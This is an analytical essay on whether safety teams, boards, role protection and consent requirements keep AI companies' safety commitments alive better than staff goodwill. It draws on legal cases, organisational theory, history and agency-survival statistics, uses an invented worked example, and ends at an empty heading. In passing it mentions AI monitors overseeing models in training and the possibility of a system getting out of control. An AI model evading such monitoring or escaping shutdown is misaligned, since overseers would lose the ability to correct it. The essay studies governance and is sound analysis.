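# Do organisational structures sustain corporate AI safety commitments better than staff goodwill?

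## What keeps a safety commitment alive: staff, bodies and rights

AI safety commitments are promises that companies make about how they will develop and release artificial intelligence. A company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities, to hold back a model that fails, or to spend part of its computing power on safety research. Governments gathered some of these promises in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 developers signed in May 2024. Companies write others themselves, usually in a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing their most capable models and responding to the results. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Most of these promises are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions,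 including the European Union and California, have begun to turn parts of them into law.

A safety promise often becomes harder to keep some time after it is made, when other people may be in charge and competitors may be closer. Whether the company keeps it depends partly on law and public pressure. It also depends on whether particular teams, boards and protected employees have the task and the power to uphold the promise, or whether the company relies on employees who happen to care.

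In August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised stronger safeguards on its models throughout training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework. The new controls include AI models that monitor other models during training and testing. They add an average of 20% to the computing that parts of training require, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

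Suppose that in August 2029 OpenAI has a new chief executive and a competitor trains its models without the extra 20%. For the monitoring to continue, whoever allocates computing power would have to keep setting the extra share aside. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter and that executives ruled on requests for more in between. At that rate, someone would have a dozen chances in three years to trim the share without announcing a change of policy. Engineers would also have to adapt the monitors to each new model, and someone with enough standing to stop a training run over an alert would have to read the alerts. If the extra share slipped from 20% to 10%, someone would have to notice and object, ideally without losing their job.

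### Goodwill, bodies and rights

Some of these people might act simply because they think the monitoring matters. Staff goodwill is the willingness of individual employees to uphold a commitment when no office, budget or right requires it. An engineer shows it by keeping the monitors working after managers have stopped asking about them. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google showed it more publicly in 2026, when they signed a letter urging government and industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI together. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that the letter fell well short of a binding commitment. Goodwill needs no charter, and people who understand the models can apply it to situations that no rule covers. But the company loses their goodwill when they leave, and nobody has a duty to replace it.

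A standing body is a team, committee, board or trust that continues when its members change. It has a mandate, meaning the task and powers it has been given. OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases, with the authority to delay a release until it is satisfied that safety concerns are resolved. Later members might care less about safety than the founding members did, but reviewing releases would still be their job.

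The power to delay a release is also an example of a protected right, the remaining basis for a commitment. Such rights are organisational, meaning that a body or office holds them, and they include access to models, a fixed budget or a veto. A body can exist without any of these rights. For example, a committee that may only advise has a mandate, but management can ignore its advice.

An individual right belongs to a person. The usual example is protection from dismissal for whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, to an authority or to the public. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, commits its signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". One listed sign of this culture is that the company does not retaliate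 against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models, provided the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. This is weaker than it may look, because the Code gives it as an example of an indicator, not as a separate duty. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the Code does not affect, offers firmer protection.

Organisational and individual rights fail in different ways. A company might have a team of eight that tests models for dangerous abilities, with guaranteed access to every new model and a fixed share of computing power. Each member also has legal protection against retaliation. If the company dissolves the team and moves its members to product work, the guaranteed access and computing power disappear because the team that held them no longer exists. The members may still report a danger, and the company still may not punish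 them for it. But nobody is testing the models any more, and over time the former members will know less that is worth reporting.

So a right held by a body, such as a committee, gets safety work done only while that body exists. Individual staff can keep their rights through a reorganisation, but those rights don't ensure that the work gets done. A company that wanted its promise to last would presumably want both. It would also want goodwill, since a committee can approve everything it reviews, and the right to report a danger is of little use if nobody is willing to use it. Structures therefore can't fully replace people who care, and are better judged by how much of a commitment remains once the people who cared most have left or lost influence.

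### Role protection

Some rules combine the two kinds of right. Role protection safeguards whoever holds a post, for example by requiring the board's consent before management can dismiss them. It protects the person, but because it is attached to the post, the next holder gets it too.

European data protection law has a well-developed example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks whether the organisation follows the law and its own policies. Article 38(3) bars the organisation from telling the officer how to do this work and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. It also requires that the officer report directly to the highest level of management.

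The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this protects in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, appointed its head of legal affairs to serve also as its data protection officer in February 2018. It gave her notice that July, saying it was restructuring and would outsource both its legal advice and its data protection. German courts held the dismissal invalid because German law allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for a cause serious enough to justify termination without notice, and the restructuring did not meet that standard. On appeal, Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the European court whether EU law allows a country to protect these officers that strongly.

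The judges answered that it does, so long as the national rule does not force a company to keep an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or fails to do the job properly. They also said that the EU rule itself bars dismissal on grounds connected with the officer's tasks, to preserve the independence of the function, and does not regulate the employment relationship in general. A company that removes its officer in a genuine reorganisation, for unrelated reasons, therefore seems not to breach the EU rule, although in Germany it would still run into the stricter national one. A minority of German legal writers object that the stricter rule puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time once appointed.

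Even an officer dismissed in breach of the rules does not necessarily get the job back. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes a Brussels case in which an officer who said he had lost his job because of his role sued for three months' salary as a protected worker, plus 17 weeks' salary for manifestly unreasonable dismissal. The employer blamed professional shortcomings unrelated to the role. Winning both claims would not have returned him to the post. An employer that badly wants an awkward officer gone may be willing to pay a few months' salary.

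At an AI company, role protection could make it safer for a head of model testing to refuse to approve a release. It would not by itself give that person staff or computing power, so a company could follow the rule and still leave the head of testing with nobody to run the tests.

### Four things that can last or lapse

That last possibility shows why the question "did the commitment last?" needs to specify which part of the commitment is meant. Four parts can persist or lapse separately: the text of the promise, the body meant to carry it out, that body's capacity, and the practice.

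The text of a commitment is the easiest part to check, because companies publish it and outsiders can compare versions. Parts of it often lapse. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, some experts praised the clearer risk categories. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025).

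A company can also drop a commitment while keeping the post attached to it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed from its safety framework the promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. It kept a narrower version that applies when it has a substantial lead over its rivals. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan was still its "responsible scaling officer", and he explained the change to the newsletter Transformer in its piece *The end of voluntary pauses*. One argument for the change came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this type of framework. He said the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. If he is right, the company had been keeping its written commitments partly at the expense of its safety practice, and keeping such commitments in place is not always good for safety.

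A company can disband a safety team and still repeat the promise that came with it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated a promise of 20% of the company's computing power for safety in August 2024. OpenAI had already disbanded the team created alongside that promise.

Capacity means the people, money and access that a body has for its task. Signatories of the EU's Code agree that their management will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible for managing risk. In Seoul, companies promised to assign "sufficient resources", which is harder to hold them to because a company can call almost any amount sufficient. A number is better, but outsiders also need to know how the company calculates it. The 20% in OpenAI's 2026 announcement is an average over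 some parts of training, so the same figure could describe much more or much less monitoring in 2029.

Practice is what people in the company do day to day, including whether they run the tests, read the results and sometimes delay a release because of them. Sociologists of organisations call the separation of a formal policy or office from this conduct decoupling. Of the four, practice matters most for safety and is the hardest to observe. Researchers can score what companies disclose, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did for 16 companies, but disclosure is only part of conduct. Bengio and colleagues list how far companies meet their voluntary commitments among the open gaps in the evidence, and note that there are still few outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks.

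### Why the comparison is hard

A finding that commitments last longer at companies with strong safety boards would not show that the boards were responsible, because founders who worry about safety tend to hire people who share that worry and may also set up boards and protections. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, ranked Anthropic first in five of six domains, including governance and technical research, and gave xAI a failing grade. If Anthropic turned out to keep more of its promises than xAI, the reason might be its structures, its staff's convictions, or the founders who chose both.

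Researchers can partly get around this problem by following a single company through a change of leadership to see which commitments survive, or by studying structures that a law has forced on willing and unwilling companies alike. Neither method fully isolates the effect of structure, because new leaders usually arrive with new commercial pressures, and a law that creates an office often also creates penalties and inspectors.

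The closure of a safety team is also better documented than a loss of goodwill, because a closure has a date, often an internal announcement, and usually a news story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of very advanced AI remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated, describing them as "people sort of individually giving up". The public has that estimate because a former employee gave it to a reporter, and there is no figure for people who stayed in their jobs but stopped raising objections. A count of publicly known failures will therefore tend to make safety bodies look more fragile than goodwill, even if goodwill fades just as fast.

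Counting surviving bodies errs in the other direction. A committee can keep its name, its members and its page on the company's website for years after anyone last brought it a difficult decision. If no release is ever delayed, an outsider cannot tell whether the committee never needed to use its power or never dared to. According to eWeek, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research said of OpenAI's 2026 slowdown that it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a company is sincere about safety. Nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other.

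The track record is also short. The first safety frameworks date from 2023, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was two and a half years old in December 2026. Few of these arrangements have yet lasted three years and been through a change of leadership. Government agencies, banks and aircraft makers have had safety and compliance offices for decades, under many leaders, though they face different pressures from a company racing to build the next model.

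## Theory: why a standing body might defend its mandate, and why it might not

Long before AI companies existed, sociologists and economists asked why some offices continue their work after their founders leave, while others survive in little more than name. Most of their theories concern governments and large employers. They suggest that people in a standing body will often defend it, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with its purpose, but that management can bypass it fairly easily unless someone outside management's control has a say.

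### Why people defend the office they work in

The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) set out the standard model of a bureaucracy. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe its core as a hierarchy of professional public servants who follow rules, are appointed on merit and have defined areas of competence. Weber's own text, reprinted in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, starts with rules that assign the organisation's regular activities to particular areas of responsibility. An official inspects factories or keeps accounts because that is the job, and a safety team would likewise continue its work even if later members worried less about safety than its founders did.

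Weber also observed that an office tends to continue after it has fulfilled its task. In the same passage, which appears in Oregon State University's *Bureaucracy*, he wrote that a higher authority is not simply entitled to take over the work of a lower one, "at least in public office". In a company, superiors usually have that right, and a chief executive can reassign almost any task. Companies therefore tend to lack the part of Weber's model that would protect a safety team from its superiors.

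A named office also helps because busy managers forget. Dobbin and Kalev, in *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces*, argue that a company's diversity goals may lapse when no office or person is responsible for them, because line managers are juggling production quotas and financial targets. They interviewed managers at 89 American firms. At an electronics company they call Global Electronics, headquarters executives spent perhaps 10 to 15% of their time on diversity, while managers in the units that designed and built products probably spent less than 3%. The company put a diversity manager in each establishment to make the unit heads slow down and look at more candidates. Safety testing similarly competes with launch dates for managers' attention.

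The sociologist Philip Selznick's 1957 book on leadership explains why people might fight for an office under threat, which duty and reminders don't. AcaWiki's *Leadership in administration* quotes him as saying that to institutionalise something is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". His test was expendability, meaning whether members would discard a structure once it became less efficient. Suppose an AI company could buy the same model tests more cheaply from an outside firm. If its engineers would still object to closing the testing team, the team has become an institution in Selznick's sense.

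That attachment needs upkeep, though. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, a chapter that revisits Selznick, describes a continual tension between an organisation's values and its economic goals, and identifies upholding both as the essential task of its leaders. This gives reason to doubt that a team's values will survive a leader who doesn't share them.

The American economists Anthony Downs and William Niskanen explained the persistence of offices without relying on values. In Niskanen's 1971 model, the head of a government bureau seeks the largest budget available, because salary, staff and reputation tend to grow with it. In 1967, Downs described several types of official, including "zealots", who care about a particular policy, and "conservers", who mainly want to keep their position and security. If Downs and Niskanen are right, even members of a safety team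 who have lost interest in safety have a reason to argue against closing the team. But they would be defending their jobs and budget, which they might protect just as well by dropping the tests that annoy management.

American anti-discrimination offices are evidence for both possibilities. *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Kelly and Dobbin, 1998) describes how employers hired specialists in the 1970s, when the federal government was actively enforcing a law with unclear requirements. The Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, but the programmes survived because the specialists had by then become a constituency for them inside the companies. The specialists also began to justify their practices as a way to make the business more efficient, and adopted the language of "diversity management". Dobbin and Kalev add that companies gradually moved the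 compliance work into separate offices, which increasingly concentrated on writing reports.

The programmes outlived the outside pressure that had produced them, partly because the people running them were willing to describe the programmes' purpose differently. A safety team might last the same way, by presenting itself as a product-quality team. Whether it still met the original commitment would depend on which tests it kept.

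### Promises that need someone else's consent

None of these theories explains how a safety team could stop its own closure. Research on credible commitments is more useful for that question. These are promises that others can believe because the person who made them cannot easily break them.

The classic case is the English Crown, which had a poor record as a borrower. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a loan of about £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617, for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown later lowered the rate to 8% on its own authority, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money.

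North and Weingast argue that a ruler can make promises believable by building a record of keeping them, or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. They rarely saw a good record suffice. A ruler has reason to repay loans if he expects to borrow again, but he cares much less about future loans when he may lose a war next year. Reputation therefore tends to fail when a ruler has the most to gain from breaking a promise. The leaders of an AI company are arguably in the same position if they think they are about to fall permanently behind a competitor, because they would then expect little future benefit from a reputation for safety.

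After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans. Parliament represented wealth holders, many of whom stood to lose if the Crown defaulted. It gained the right to audit government spending, and it earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, so the king no longer decided whether to pay it. Judges, who had served at the king's pleasure, could now lose office only through a criminal conviction or the action of both houses of Parliament, an early form of role protection.

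Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6–8% by the end of the decade. North and Weingast take much more borrowing at lower rates as a sign that lenders now trusted the government to pay.

Historians dispute parts of this. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' arguments that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. The article still credits constitutional reforms, but different ones.

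Stasavage (2002) raises an objection that matters more for AI companies. Using evidence from eighteenth-century England and France, *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* argues that adding people who can block a decision makes a government's promises more credible only under some conditions. The effect depends on how partisan interests divide the society, which coalitions form across different issues, and how far the government delegates the management of its debt. Parliament's veto protected lenders when people who sided with them had enough influence over it.

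The equivalent question at an AI company is what whoever holds the veto wants. If closing the safety team requires the consent of a board whose members hold large amounts of company stock, the requirement may do little to protect the team. The analogy is also imperfect. The Crown kept its promises partly because it needed more loans, Parliament controlled the taxes, and Parliament had already helped to dethrone two kings. Most of the people a safety commitment protects have no money to withhold from the company. Its own researchers are the most like the lenders, because the company needs their work and they can leave.

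### Offices that exist mainly for show

Even if the body keeps its name, staff and budget, it may not carry out its mandate. The best-known reason for this doubt comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its chart of offices, stated goals and policies) from what its members do each day. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations often adopt offices because the law, public opinion or professional fashion expects them. One of their examples is the programmes that companies took on as safety and pollution became public issues. Having the expected office brings legitimacy and resources, which help the organisation survive whether or not the office achieves anything.

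But taking the office seriously costs money and slows down other work. Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupling lets an organisation keep the office without taking on these burdens. Managers leave its goals vague, delegate its work to professionals whom nobody inspects closely, collect little data on results, and turn any inspections into a ritual. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

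An organisation can be decoupled without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations depend on a general assumption of good faith, and that committed members often keep things going informally. Staff goodwill may therefore be what sustains a company's AI safety commitments even when the standing body gets the credit, and an outsider would discover this only after the committed staff had left.

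They expected decoupling mostly where outsiders struggle to judge the product. A car is easier to inspect than a school's effect on a pupil, and safety work at an AI company looks more like the school's work. Nobody sees the accident that a test prevented, and a team that finds no dangerous ability may have tested a safe model or tested badly. A ceremonial team might last longer than a serious one, since it costs little to run, delays nothing and reassures regulators.

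Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode on her work, lists three features of a law that leave organisations to work out what compliance means: ambiguous terms, a focus on the organisation's procedures, and weak enforcement. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers responded by creating offices and grievance procedures, which courts could come to treat as evidence of reasonable effort whether or not they reduced discrimination. Edelman, Erlanger and Lande's earlier *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (1991) examined what happens to the underlying right when employers handle complaints themselves. Employers cannot forbid staff from taking a complaint to the authorities, but they can encourage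 other routes.

Voluntary AI commitments have all three features, often to a greater degree. The Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" for safety is an example of the first. If regulators come to accept a safety committee as proof that a company manages its risks, the company will have good reason to keep the committee but little reason to follow its advice.

Still, plenty of offices avoid decoupling. The diversity chief at a Boston-area electronics firm told Dobbin and Kalev that she kept asking hiring managers why they had chosen one candidate over another. It is hard to call that ceremonial. She could see individual decisions and ask managers to explain them, which a committee that receives a quarterly summary cannot do.

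### How management can steer a body without closing it

Closing a safety team attracts attention. A chief executive who finds one inconvenient can instead replace its members, cut its budget or restrict the information it receives.

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, showed how much room OpenAI's safety framework left for this as of October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to send a case to leadership and the board, and could recommend ways to reduce the risk. Leadership then chose what to do, and the board could overrule it.

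The board formally had final authority, but the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members and chair and only had to consult the board about them. Membership rotated every year, which left little time to build experience, and Caputo found nothing in the framework that protected members of the group or the Preparedness Team from removal. If the Preparedness Team reported a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend that the company do nothing. The board depended on these two bodies to learn about risks, so the chief executive in effect chose the people whose information the board needed to oversee the chief executive's decisions. Caputo describes what the rules allowed and gives no example of a chief executive using them to suppress a warning.

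A company can also use money and information to influence a board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that a company can use direct funding as leverage over a board's decisions. It can also withhold information, deliver it late or bury the important part in a long document. They suggest that a board might get the information it needs by building relationships with a few trusted employees. A board that does this again depends on goodwill, because it stays informed only as long as some staff are willing to talk to it.

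Members of a safety body can see all this too, and they may adjust their behaviour. Schuett and colleagues note that an internal board, made up of employees, relies on good relationships to get anything done, that management can disband it, and that its members have little protection if they push for unpopular measures. The head of such a board might doubt whether a new model is ready. Objecting might delay the launch by a month, but it might also lead the chief executive to ask why the company needs the board. The head could reasonably decide to save the board's influence for a more dangerous model, and then reason the same way about the next one.

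Downs's conservers would behave like this out of self-interest, but a sincere safety advocate might too. This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument that self-preservation makes a body durable, because the members' wish to keep the body going can stop them from using its powers.

### Borrowing from independent agencies

Caputo proposes treating a company's safety teams somewhat like independent government agencies. His main example is the US Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also funds itself from interest on government securities, so it need not ask Congress for money each year. Without such protection, Caputo argues, a president might push it to overheat the economy before every election.

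He proposed protecting members of OpenAI's Preparedness Team and Safety Advisory Group from removal. The board would have to ratify appointments, whereas previously the chief executive only had to consult it. The company would also set aside money for both bodies that did not depend on its continued growth, so that members could oppose management without risking their livelihoods. These proposals closely resemble the English reforms after 1688, which gave judges secure tenure, earmarked taxes and required Parliament's consent.

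Schuett and colleagues go into more detail, dividing the design of an AI ethics board into five questions: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. Their answers are broadly similar to Caputo's. They want a board to choose its own later members, because otherwise the company could change the board's direction over time. They would require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's charter, to remove a member, and would never allow removal over the substance of a member's decisions.

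They also think a board's legal structure limits how binding its decisions can be. Making a company legally obey a board of its own employees is very difficult, perhaps impossible, but an external board can sign a contract with the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, works through a trust that Meta funds several years in advance. In 2023 it was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions. Even then, a company that ignores a binding decision faces at worst a claim for breach of contract, and an AI company that expects to earn billions from a model might accept that risk.

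Outside members are also slower to learn how a company works, and few companies are likely to give such a board real power. A board may be unable to decide anything if the quorum or the required majority is too high, and it may be unable to respond to an emergency if only the company can call a special meeting. Although their paper is about structure, Schuett and colleagues make a significant concession to the case for goodwill by concluding that most of a board's value depends on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its mission.

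Caputo admits that the protected teams he proposes would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise go into useful products, and he notes that American courts have been turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons. He also thinks that companies would still need outside regulation. A more basic problem is that the teams draw their authority from the board. If a chief executive can replace the board, as happened in effect at OpenAI in November 2023, the new directors could remove the teams' protections.

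Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that any such design can hold. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) draws five lessons from the turmoil at OpenAI. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he accepts that a company serious about a social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives. But he expects the profit motive to weaken these constraints over time, a process that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", and says no corporate planner has yet found a fully reliable way to prevent it. Independence alone would not be enough, because directors who are free of investors still need a reason to pursue the social goal.

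Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2024, raises the reason that seems hardest to answer, which is that a rival can hire a company's staff. When Microsoft prepared to employ Sam Altman and key colleagues after his dismissal, it was close to acquiring OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Researchers can take their knowledge to a company with a weaker board, whereas a seventeenth-century king could not move his kingdom out of Parliament's reach. Tallarita adds that even a perfectly binding charter would make it harder for a company to raise money, because investors would prefer a competitor that was vaguer about whether it would pursue profit.

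More recently, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found a related conflict built into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company raises billions from investors who want a profit, but lets self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up so that its AI benefits humanity. Fried and Reiter think this tension may be unmanageable.

Tallarita's argument is stronger for some commitments than for others. Researchers are unlikely to leave, or investors to sell, because a company spends a week testing a model before release. A protected team could probably keep such a small promise for a long time. But the pressures he describes would apply in full to a promise to hold back a company's best model while a competitor sells a similar one. He concludes that only governments can handle the catastrophic risks, partly because a board's power to shut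 a system down may be useless once the system is out of control.

### A worked example

The invented numbers below illustrate how these arguments fit together, though real survival rates for offices and teams may be quite different.

Suppose that a company has pledged to run a costly safety test before every release, and that eight employees support the pledge. It takes at least four of them to run the test and persuade the company to allow time for it. Each remaining supporter has a 25% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, and the company replaces none of those who leave. On average, 6 supporters will remain after one year, 4.5 after two and about 3.4 after three. Although that last average is below the four needed, there is a 46% chance that at least four supporters will remain after three years.

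Now suppose a standing team runs the test and replaces any member who leaves, but each year management has a 20% chance of abolishing the team. The team's chance of lasting three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If management needs consent from outside the company to abolish the team, and this cuts the yearly chance to 5%, the team's chance of lasting three years rises to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%.

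| Time since the pledge | At least four supporters remain | Team exists, 20% yearly risk | Team exists, 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 years | 76% | 64% | 90% |
| 3 years | 46% | 51% | 86% |
| 5 years | 10% | 33% | 77% |

For the first two years, the unprotected team is less likely to preserve the test than the eight supporters, who started with twice the number they needed, but by the third year the team is slightly more likely to do so. Requiring consent makes a much larger difference than having a team. Over five years, goodwill does badly mainly because nobody replaces the people who leave, so a steady budget for hiring people who care about the test might work as well as a formal mandate.

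The figures in the team columns are also too high, because they count every team that still exists, whether or not it runs tests. If a third of the surviving teams existed in name only, the 86% would fall to about 57%.

Having both the supporters and the ordinary team gives less protection if a single event can end both. With a 46% chance that the supporters are still in place after three years and a 51% chance that the team is, the chance that at least one remains would be about 74% if their fates were independent. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that a new chief executive arrives within the three years, closes the team and drives away most of the supporters, so that the company loses both. If the overall odds for each stay the same, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 58%.

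This could happen without anyone announcing that the pledge is over. Suppose six supporters remain after the first year, five of them on the team. The new chief executive, worried about a competitor, dissolves the team and moves its members to product work. Three of the five supporters resign. That leaves three supporters in the company, one fewer than the test needs, and running the test is no longer part of anyone's job.

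A consent requirement could prevent this, provided the new chief executive does not choose the people who must consent. If a new board arrives at the same time, the requirement may remain in the charter, but the directors applying it will be the ones who wanted the new chief executive.

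## Statistical evidence from government agencies and large companies

Political scientists have traced the fate of hundreds of American government agencies, so they can estimate how long a standing body tends to last and what helps it survive. Their figures suggest that a body's independence matters more than its mere existence. Comparable figures for offices inside companies are scarce. The best company data instead measure whether an office achieves anything while it exists, and they suggest that making a particular person or committee responsible for a goal brings some progress towards it.

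### How often agencies end

Scholars long assumed that government agencies almost never die. Kaufman (1976) tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, using more than 400 units of federal executive departments that existed in 1923 or 1973. By 1973, 27 of the 1923 units, or about 15%, no longer existed.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that 251 of 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997, or 59% (the article misprints this as 62%). Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data without the agencies that were always meant to be temporary and still counted 227 endings among 398 agencies, or 57%.

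Most of the gap probably comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would appear in neither of the two years he compared, so he missed many of the short-lived ones. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that he admitted his selection leaned heavily towards continuity. It adds that many of his agencies performed core functions of the state, which governments rarely give up. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, which is the fairer test for a new safety team. His 59% underestimates how many of his agencies will eventually close, because some were only a few years old in 1997.

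Lewis's definition of termination also matters. He used the government's own list of terminated agencies, but left out those that had only changed their name or moved intact into another department. An agency that lost its name and changed its functions counted as terminated even if much of its work continued elsewhere. In 1995, for example, Congress closed the National Biological Service as an independent agency, although most of its staff and functions moved to the United States Geological Survey.

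Some terminations even accompanied a stronger commitment. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it abolished four smaller narcotics agencies, all of which appear in the data as terminated. The 59% therefore measures how often agencies disappeared, and the government abandoned the underlying work less often. A company can drop such work more freely. Congress usually leaves in place the law that requires an agency's work, so someone must continue it, whereas a company that closes a safety team may have no duty to continue the tests.

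### New leaders, and old friends

Political turnover was one of the main threats to an agency's survival. Lewis estimated that the yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. If one party controlled both the presidency and Congress when an agency was created and the other party later controlled both, the risk more than tripled. A new majority in the House of Representatives made little difference unless the presidency also changed parties.

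A new chief executive may therefore threaten a safety team less if the board that created the team is still in place. This protection is weaker in companies than in government, though, because directors often choose a chief executive they agree with, and neither needs to win an election to remove the other.

Hostile successors do not explain every closure. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organisations that the US government set up between 1933 and 1936 as part of the New Deal, its response to the Depression. Only 16 still existed in 2007. A Democratic president and Congress, the combination that had created these organisations, carried out 83% of the closures. More than half lasted 12 years or less and never faced a Republican president or Congress. The Reagan administration, which had promised to cut bureaucracy, abolished none of them.

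Some of these closures were not failures. Eight of the organisations provided relief during the Depression, and they lasted about eight years on average. But the pattern should worry anyone who expects a safety team to be secure while its founders are in charge, because founders can merge teams, change their minds or decide that a job is finished.

### Does independence from the president help?

An American president can influence an agency by reorganising it, reviewing its budget, or choosing and dismissing its leaders. Congress can limit each power when it designs an agency. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) used nearly the same data to examine whether agencies with such protection last longer. He adjusted for each agency's function, whether it was meant to be temporary, whether it had its own line in the budget, and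 whether the president's party controlled Congress when the agency began.

The largest well-supported difference was in budget review. Most agencies must submit their budget requests to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which can change them before Congress sees them. Agencies outside this review had close to a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with about 20% for the rest. Agencies that Congress created by statute also had a 10 to 15 percentage point higher chance of lasting 15 years than those created by executive action.

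Rules about agency leaders gave more mixed results. Fixed terms for leaders raised an agency's chance of lasting 50 years from about 25% to 35%, though this estimate was the least certain. Limits on how many leaders could come from one party more than doubled that chance.

After adjusting for the other features, Lewis found that agencies with a single head were about three times as likely to last 50 years as those under a board or commission. He suggests that commissions are easier targets because critics see them as slow and inefficient. However, commissions with both fixed terms and party limits lasted substantially longer than other agencies.

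Fifty years is a long time for an AI company, so the table gives approximate results for shorter periods, calculated from Lewis's published survival formula and estimates. It compares four designs, assuming an agency with none of the other features in his model.

| Design of the agency | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head, created by executive action | 80% | 68% | 49% |
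| Single head, created by statute | 88% | 79% | 63% |
| Commission, created by statute, no protection for members | 76% | 63% | 43% |
| Commission, created by statute, with fixed terms and party limits | 97% | 93% | 83% |

The two commissions differ only in how much control the president has over their members, yet the protected one is almost twice as likely to still exist after ten years. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was more like the unprotected commission under the safety framework the company published in December 2023, because the chief executive appointed its members and nothing in the framework protected them from removal. The percentages are imprecise, especially in the last row, because only 23 agencies in the data had party limits.

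Boin and colleagues found that New Deal organisations with a board or commission lasted 33.7 years on average, against 23.6 for those without one. This seems to contradict the finding on commissions, but these are raw averages, and organisations with boards may have lasted longer because of other features they often shared. Organisations outside any existing bureaucracy averaged 35.9 years, and those inside one 22.8. Those created by law averaged 36.9 years, whereas the eight that began with an executive or departmental order averaged 8.5. Boin and colleagues conclude that design matters, but that its effects change over an organisation's life and that the ability to adapt may be just as important.

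### Why the protected agencies lasted

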